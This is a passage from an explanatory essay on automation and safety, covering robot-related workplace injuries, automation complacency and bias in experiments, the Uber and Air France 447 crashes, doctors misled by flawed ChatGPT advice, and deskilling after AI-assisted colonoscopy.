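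Undercounting explains little of this. Ang and colleagues point out that Layne's keywords left out terms such as "manipulator", but he would have had to miss about 26 deaths for every one he found to reach even 42 a year. The types of death also don't match. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, 83% of Layne's cases involved stationary robots, so one would expect a rise in deaths involving machinery, but the model shows no significant rise in these. About 25 of its 42 deaths involve vehicles and 2 involve tools and equipment.

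Robots may cause deaths indirectly, because a factory that produces more needs more deliveries, and more lorries on the road mean more crashes. This would be a harm of automation, even though no fence or interlock could prevent it. Testing the idea would require data on freight traffic.

The death rate could also rise because workers move into more dangerous jobs, even if no job becomes more dangerous. Suppose a state has 900,000 factory workers, of whom 2 per 100,000 die each year, and 100,000 drivers, of whom 25 per 100,000 die, for a total of 43 deaths. If robots replace 50,000 factory workers and they all become drivers, the total rises to between 54 and 55. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reviews research which found that American areas with more robots lost jobs. Ang and colleagues adjust for manufacturing's share of employment, which should remove some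 of this effect, but not the effect of workers moving between other jobs, such as from shop work to driving. Deaths rose among people aged 45 to 54 and those over 64, but not clearly among those in between, a pattern that does not show whether such moves explain the increase.

The result may also come from weaknesses in the data. With only 33 states, a few unusual ones can change the estimate a lot, and the death counts include farmers, builders and lorry drivers as well as factory workers. The paper's standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 10 to 74 around its figure of 42. When the researchers adjusted only for the age, sex and race of the population, the estimate was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It became statistically significant only when they also adjusted for unemployment and the mix of industries, both of which robots can change. The model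 also shows a significant rise in deaths from "persons, plants, animals, and minerals", which is hard to connect with robots and suggests that the states that gained robots differed in some other way. A shift between jobs and the weaknesses of the state data are more likely explanations than thousands of unnoticed robot accidents.

### Europe and Asia

Studies from other countries do not find extra deaths. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) studied manufacturing in the European Union between 2011 and 2019 and found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. At that rate, doubling the number of robots would lower deaths by less than 1%.

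*Robot Adoption and Occupational Health* (Filomena and Principe, 2025) found that robots reduced both fatal and nonfatal accidents in Italy between 2008 and 2018, mainly among men. It suggests that workers moved to less physical and less risky tasks. In South Korea, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Kim, 2026) found fewer compensation claims per insured worker where there were more robots, with the largest drop in claims for permanent disability. The Korean finding is better evidence than the decline in robot-related claims in Ohio because it covers injuries of every kind. It also suggests that the benefit can extend beyond minor injuries.

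The largest estimates come from China, where the number of industrial robots rose from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019. *Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 0.25 fewer serious accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per 1,000 residents. It estimates that robots account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in accidents over those years and more than 70% of the fall in deaths.

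Those figures are too large to take literally. China recorded 0.218 serious accidents per 1,000 residents in 2013, so by that estimate one more robot per 1,000 workers would have prevented more accidents than occurred. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that local officials have reasons to hide accidents, so they checked the official numbers against a household health survey and internet searches about injury compensation, and found the same direction of effect in both. That makes it likely that robots reduced accidents, but not that they account for most of the reduction.

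In the household survey, most of the benefit came from people's existing jobs becoming safer, and very little from people losing their jobs. The gains went mainly to people with less education and those doing heavy factory work. *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) also found that the benefit in China went to less educated workers. The two studies differ on age, with Luo and colleagues finding the largest gains among older workers and *Pain or Anxiety?* finding a clear effect only among the young.

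### Amazon's warehouses

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, workers walk 10 to 20 miles a day to fetch goods. In a robotic one, wheeled robots carry the shelves to people who stand at a station and add or remove items. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. An injury counted as severe if the worker missed work, for example after a fall or a broken bone. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains and strains that led to lighter duties.

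Whether injuries rose overall depends on how common each kind was to begin with, which these percentages do not show. If a traditional warehouse has equal numbers of severe and non-severe injuries, the total rises by about 18%. The total falls only if severe injuries were nearly twice as common as non-severe ones.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to the pace of work. Walking to a shelf is tiring, but it gives the arms and back a break between items. When robots replace that walking, workers lift and reach for the whole shift, and managers can raise the target. In online posts the researchers analysed, workers described robotic sites as less exhausting but reported pick rates (the number of items a person takes from the shelves in an hour) two to three times as high in some cases. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers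 safer* describes these posts and adds that the rise in minor injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays. This seasonal pattern supports the explanation, because the robots are there all year but injuries rose most when orders surged.

Nicholas Anway, then a Harvard law student, describes the case of Candace Dixon, an Amazon worker who had to shelve an item every 11 seconds and damaged her back after handling nearly 100,000 items in two months. Anway cites newspaper reporting that robots had raised the average target from about 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400. According to a Senate HELP Committee report, Amazon rarely tells workers their exact targets but disciplines or dismisses those who fall behind.

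Whether minor injuries rise or fall depends on whether they are counted per hour or per item. If people handle two to three times as many items an hour and have 77% more minor injuries, then minor injuries per item have fallen by somewhere between a tenth and two-fifths. Handling the same number of parcels might therefore injure fewer people in total, even though each remaining worker gets hurt more often. For a worker deciding whether to take the job, the relevant measure is the rate per hour.

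Amazon says that its robots make work safer, and reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both lost-time injuries and *recordable* injuries (all those needing more than basic first aid) than its other sites. Critics report the opposite for earlier years. Anway quotes the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, as finding that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than other sites. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal put the difference at 50% for 2016–2019, according to Engadget.

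The disagreement is partly about which injuries count as serious. The coalition includes those that lead to lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues class them as non-severe. But this difference cannot explain a 54% gap unless light-duty injuries were already several times as common as lost-time ones. The rest of the gap may reflect other differences between the sites, since the coalition and Amazon both compare raw rates, and robotic warehouses may differ from others in size, age and the goods they handle.

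The two sides also measure Amazon's progress from different years. Amazon says its recordable rate in the United States fell 28% between 2019 and 2023. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found a drop of less than 2% between 2020 and 2023. If both are right, nearly all the improvement came between 2019 and 2020. Amazon has since reported that its worldwide recordable rate was 43% lower in 2025 than in 2019, and its lost-time rate 70% lower.

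The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) shows that Amazon's lost-time injuries in the United States halved between 2021 and 2024, from 2.4 to 1.2 per 100 workers, while light-duty injuries stood at 4.5 in both years. Amazon's warehouses still had an injury rate 66% higher than other companies' warehouses. A falling lost-time rate can mean that fewer people get badly hurt, or that more injured people stay at work on lighter tasks. The same doubt applies to the study by Burtch and colleagues. If robotic sites have more light work to offer injured people, some injuries will be counted as non-severe there even though they are no milder.

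### When the danger goes away and when it changes

Robots remove danger when they take over a whole harmful task, such as moving hot castings or the repetitive work of welding. When they take over only part of a task and a person has to repeat the rest faster, they change the type of danger. For example, a robot that brings shelves to a warehouse worker creates more repetitive work. This may be why factories and warehouses show opposite patterns. In American factories, light-duty injuries fell and lost-time injuries hardly changed, while in Amazon's robotic warehouses, lost-time injuries fell and light-duty injuries rose.

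The European results suggest that management also matters. De Simone and colleagues found benefits only in high-technology industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. Their Social Europe article, *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025), names Finland, Denmark and Belgium as the countries with the strongest protection, and reports a weaker effect in a middle group that includes Germany. They found no significant effect in countries such as Poland, Hungary and Greece. They suggest that companies competing mainly on cost use robots to speed up work and spend less on training.

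That explanation fits what happened at Amazon, but the evidence for it is not settled. The same researchers group countries differently in a later account, the International Federation of Robotics' *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*. It divides them by whether works councils, which represent employees inside a company, share in decisions or are only consulted. Germany, previously in the middle group, is now an example of a country where robots help most. Both versions support the idea that workers' influence matters, but they differ on which countries show it. Countries with strong works councils may also have better inspectors or newer factories, and a comparison of 18 countries cannot easily separate the effects of these factors from those of the councils.

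Workplace statistics also leave out harm to people who lose their jobs or fear that they will. Gihleb and colleagues found that in the American areas they studied, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with 10.5% more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany, where robots did not cause large job losses, they found less disability among workers with more robot exposure and no significant effect on mental health.

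## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

When a machine makes decisions, someone usually has the job of watching it. Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor's attention fades when nothing happens, and that the machine leaves the supervisor only the hard parts of the work. Forcing people to pay attention doesn't work well. Managers often make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

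An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If someone leaves a window open in winter, a thermostat keeps the room warm by running the boiler harder, and nobody notices until the boiler reaches full power and the room goes cold. In a chemical plant, the operator would have to take over at that point, when the process is already beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

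She also thought supervisors face an impossible task. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the supervisor's judgment when the two disagree.

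I think this last point goes too far.

 

A supervisor can be worse at a task overall than the machine and still catch some of its mistakes. Someone who can't multiply four-digit numbers in their head can still tell that a till is wrong when it charges £4,000 for a sandwich.

People also have reason to check less because checking rarely finds anything. Suppose a nurse spends ten seconds checking each dose that a computer calculates, and the computer is wrong once in 10,000 doses. She will spend about 28 hours checking for every error she finds. At 100 doses a shift, that is one error every 100 shifts. If the error could kill someone, those 28 hours are well worth spending. But on any given day she will almost certainly find nothing, and skipping the checks will almost certainly have no consequences.

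This makes it hard to say when someone is being complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check less often than the machine's failure rate justifies. By that standard, a supervisor who misses a very rare failure may have been checking often enough.

### Not looking, and looking but following the machine anyway

Complacency and automation bias often occur together, but researchers have tested them separately, because a person can look at all the evidence and still follow the machine.

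*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Volunteers at a simulated cockpit had to keep a target centred, manage the fuel and monitor gauges. An automatic system dealt with most gauge faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same throughout for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, and about 33% when it stayed the same.

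Volunteers caught nearly all the faults when watching the gauges was their only task, so they were able to see them. When they were busy, they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. Volunteers whose system had a constant level of reliability did about equally badly whether it handled 88% of the faults or only 56%, so in this experiment consistency made people careless even when the system wasn't good.

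The classic experiment on automation bias is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that alerted them when something needed attention and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. Several times the computer failed to report a problem that the gauges showed. Students with the computer responded to about 59% of these problems, while students who had only the gauges responded to about 97%. Missing a problem because the machine didn't report it is an *error of omission*.

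The computer also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong. The students followed this advice, an *error of commission*, about two-thirds of the time. They had little training and nobody's life depended on them, so the exact rates probably don't apply to pilots. But the gauges-only group missed almost no problems, which shows that the computer caused most of the misses in the group that used it.

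### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people check less when a machine does more, failures should do more damage in highly automated systems. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this using 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers calculated how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 (more automation always went with worse performance) to +1 (always better). The average was +0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

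The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose the action, with an average of −0.90 after a breakdown. This may be because people who have to choose an action themselves keep track of what is going on. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Both, including the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, come from the same group. The finding is plausible, but other researchers need to test it.

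Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about real workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four show no consistent pattern. In their own experiment, with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a plant's control room, more automation made no difference to how well the operators did their main task. It improved their understanding of what the plant was doing, which under the lumberjack effect should have got worse.

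This is a good reason not to apply the student results directly to a control room. But only one of the five experiments in their comparison, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect. Researchers have hardly tested the lumberjack effect on professionals, so the objection doesn't show that professionals are immune to it.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that "more" and "less" automation are useful categories in complicated systems. Several airlines once gave their pilots a fixed ranking of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit the levels.

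### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

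| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Software switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Software classes her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
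| 1.2 | Software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | – |

The car detected Herzberg in time but failed to predict where she was going. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

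Uber's own software provided one of two kinds of emergency braking that might still have saved her. It could brake hard, but its designers had made it wait one second first because they worried about false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Nothing warned the operator when the delay began.

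The other was Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which came with the car. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on.

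Vasquez had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show she hadn't. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to avoid hitting her.

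Vasquez was used to seeing nothing go wrong. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited research in which people detected fewer failures when failures were rare. Streaming a show for the whole trip looks more like a choice than a lapse of attention, and drivers of ordinary cars use their phones too. But Vasquez had looked away for 26.5 seconds earlier that evening without crashing, and someone driving an ordinary car would probably crash if they did that.

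The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about complacency. Other factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers.

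Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and prosecutors did not charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Whether a backup driver should carry so much of the blame is a separate question from what caused the crash.

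The case supports the erosion argument's claim that people stop checking. It doesn't show that delegating to a good machine is dangerous, because this machine was poor. A poor machine with an inattentive supervisor is the worst combination in the earlier model's table. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Either better software or Volvo's automatic brakes could have prevented the death, even with nobody watching the road.

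### Drivers who are supposed to keep watching

Vasquez was a paid operator in an experimental car, but millions of ordinary drivers now have a similar job in cars with partial automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partially automated driving with ordinary driving.

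Drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on, by about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. They also did other things more, such as using a phone. That increase was large in three simulator samples, but small and not statistically significant in seven samples from real roads. Drivers may be less careful in a simulator because they can't get hurt. But most of the road studies put an experimenter in the car, which probably made drivers behave better than they would alone.

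A few studies followed drivers for longer. In one, ten people used partial automation for four weeks. They handled their phones more with the system on than with it off, but only in the second half of the study. This is consistent with complacency growing as people get used to a machine, though ten people are too few to be sure.

Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between driving a car and supervising an automated one, so supervising may take as much effort as driving. If so, drivers may look away because they think it is safe, rather than because they are bored, which is the usual explanation.

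The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two Tesla crashes, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in 2018. In 2024, NHTSA finished a review of 467 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

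These crashes show that some drivers do stop watching, with serious results. Comparisons of crash and insurance records are more useful for finding out whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than simpler features such as automatic emergency braking already did.

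That result fits two explanations. Partial automation may have very little effect on safety, or it may prevent some crashes and cause about as many through inattention. The records usually don't show whether the system was on at the time, so researchers can't use them to tell which explanation is right. In either case, a driver who wants to be safer gets most of the benefit from automatic braking, which brakes when the driver fails to and needs no supervision.

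### Doctors and wrong advice

Hospitals that use AI often plan to have a doctor check its output. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that this plan assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested the assumption in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

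Researchers gave 44 doctors six fictional cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to judge its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

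Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, assuming both groups did equally well on the rest. The course on AI did not prevent the loss, although without an untrained group we can't tell whether it helped.

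The trial doesn't show that doctors trust machines more than other sources, because no group received the same errors from a human source. A doctor who heard the same mistake from a respected colleague, or read it in a textbook, might have scored just as badly. The trial does show that doctors often fail to catch wrong advice that they are free to ignore, and the harm to the patient is the same whether or not that advice comes from a machine.

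The trial also can't show whether the AI helps overall, because every doctor had access to it. In practice, the AI's advice would presumably be wrong less than half the time. If it were wrong in one case in 20, a loss of 28 points on that case would lower the average score by 1.4 points. Sound advice would need to add only about 1.5 points to each of the other 19 cases to offset that. But doctors who rarely see an error may check less, so each error could lower scores by more than it did in the trial.

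### Taking more risk because a machine protects you

People can also respond to a safety device by taking more risk, which is called *risk compensation*. The best-known example comes from Munich taxis in the 1980s. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. In *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (1994), Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe a taxi company that fitted them to some of its cars but not to others that were otherwise the same.

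Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Observers also rode along on ordinary trips without telling the drivers why. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. They seem to have used the extra safety to get around faster, which makes sense for someone paid by the trip.

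Risk compensation doesn't always cancel the whole benefit of a safety feature. In a long-term study of American vehicles for NHTSA, Kahane and Dang (2009) found that anti-lock brakes reduced non-fatal crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, with almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Most drivers have less reason to hurry than a taxi driver. They may also not know that their car has anti-lock brakes, and so can't respond to the added protection. Drivers can feel a partially automated car steering itself, so they would probably compensate more for it.

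### What keeps people checking?

Telling people to pay attention often fails. Uber banned phones, trained its operators for three weeks and told them to keep their hands just above the wheel. Letting people see the machine make mistakes may work better. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people whose automatic aid had made mistakes during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

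Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators checking by making machines fail more often, because operators would stop trusting the machines. Airport scanners avoid this problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into some X-ray images, which gives screeners something to find without making the scanners any less reliable.

Monitoring the human supervisor can also help, if someone acts on what it reveals. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators on camera breaking its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But it usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and nobody had reported Vasquez.

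Many new cars monitor the driver's attention with a camera that follows the eyes or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. When the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a warning, which gets stronger if the driver ignores it. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The number of warnings that got stronger fell by about two-thirds after the first week, partly because drivers learned the timing of the warnings and fitted other activities in between. The warnings changed what drivers did, but a driver who touches the wheel when warned may still not be watching the road.

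Another approach is to tell people when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again putting deliberate errors in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

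This makes sense given the nurse's 28 hours of checking. With a warning light, she can spend her ten-second checks on the doses it flags, so each check is more likely to find an error. The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so if all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when it should be red. Doctors who get used to a reliable light may also stop checking the cases it marks green.

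Checking everything is not a good solution either. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Adding people doesn't guarantee safety, as the overdose at the San Francisco hospital showed.

If a machine is much better than the people who check it, the best solution may be to stop having them check it. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, it also outperforms doctors and AI working together, because doctors sometimes overrule it when it is right. Removing doctors from those tasks would end the problem of inattentive checking. But doctors would still have to make the diagnosis when the AI is unavailable, and by then they may be out of practice.

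## Do people lose the skills they need when the machine fails?

A supervisor who pays full attention still has to know what to do, and some kinds of knowledge last much longer than others. People who haven't ridden a bicycle for ten years can usually still ride one, but they may not remember the way to a house they once cycled to every week.

The same is true of flying. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still read the dials and work the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing when something was wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount this experiment in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* and point out that flying regulations reflect its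 result. A pilot who flies by sight, without passengers, can go almost two years without practice, while the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers now handle much of the mental work. One follows the route, and another warns the crew when an instrument fails. Pilots might keep their skills if they check the computer's work in their heads rather than letting their minds drift.

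### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The researchers tested hand skills by switching off the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised this way even sometimes. On the way to the airport, the pilots left their course once in 48 attempts and strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never left their course and strayed that far from their altitude once. These differences could be due to chance, and the researchers judged the pilots' hand skills to be rusty but largely intact.

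The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to approach a runway, break off the landing and climb away, using radio beacons instead of the computer that normally follows the route. They had all learned to do this early in their training but no longer practised it.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
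| Set the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Recognize the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

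The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed a problem, but many didn't follow up on it. When one altimeter began to lag, 12 of the 16 pilots relied on it and left their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit still worked. In another test, every speed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots trusted the readings until the control column shook to warn them of a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Half the pilots got at most two of these warnings, and the other half got between four and 13.

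Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings. This fits the idea that people lose a skill if they stop following what the machine does. But pilots whose minds wander may simply be less careful. The experiment also didn't test these pilots before they had used automation, or compare them with pilots who never had. It is good evidence that experienced pilots lacked skills they would need if the computers failed, but weaker evidence that using the computers was the cause.

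### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the plane's last minutes from flight recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

At about two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, near storm clouds. At 2:10:05, the speed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the *pitot probes*, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally stops a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall.

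The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague correctly said that they had lost the speed readings. The procedure for this failure tells pilots what nose angle and engine power to set, but neither man called for it. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed down. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began to sound continuously. A pilot has to lower the nose to get out of a stall, but the copilot increased the power and kept pulling up.

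When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because its measured speed had dropped below 60 knots and the system treated its readings as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose for a while, the readings became valid and the alarm started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The crew never understood that they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

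The original fault was brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display did so for 61 seconds at most.

The BEA found failings in the training, the displays and the crew's actions. The copilots' training met the legal requirements, but they had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or following the procedure for lost speed readings there. Airline pilots in general had little experience of stalls, and their simulator exercises were too repetitive and familiar to prepare them for surprises.

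The displays made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but instead of a clear message about this, the crew saw a series of messages about its consequences. The screens did not confirm the stall warning, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight director kept disappearing and reappearing, and may have led the copilot to think he was doing the right thing.

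The BEA found that the copilot at the controls moved them abruptly and then did too little to correct the climb, that the other copilot was slow to notice the climb, and that neither used the procedure. Their cooperation broke down within a minute. The captain had left the cockpit without clearly saying who was in charge. But crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to use the same procedure, which suggests that the problem went beyond these two men. Air France already knew that the probes could ice up, and had modified the first of its aircraft the day before the flight left Rio.

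Strictly speaking, this isn't deskilling, because nobody had taught the copilots the skill. Automation probably contributed by making the skill seem unnecessary. An autopilot normally flies the cruise, so pilots get little practice flying it by hand. Passengers are in the same danger whether a pilot has forgotten a skill or never learned it, but a refresher course only helps a pilot who has forgotten.

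Most pilots might have reacted better. In the simulator test, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. However, people in an experiment expect something to go wrong, and these pilots felt the warning through the controls.

### Doctors who get used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

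*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, and was on for some days and off for others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

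A before-and-after study can't prove that AI caused the drop, because other things changed between the two periods. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long each examination took.

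The results with AI also raise doubts. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% the same doctors had found before they had any AI. In randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that even the AI couldn't make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case much of the drop without AI may have nothing to do with skill. The fall from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

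The drop was also concentrated in the five women among the 19 doctors, who account for more than 60% of it. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Anyone who has an unusually good three months is likely to do worse in the next three, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the two clinics that started with the highest rates.

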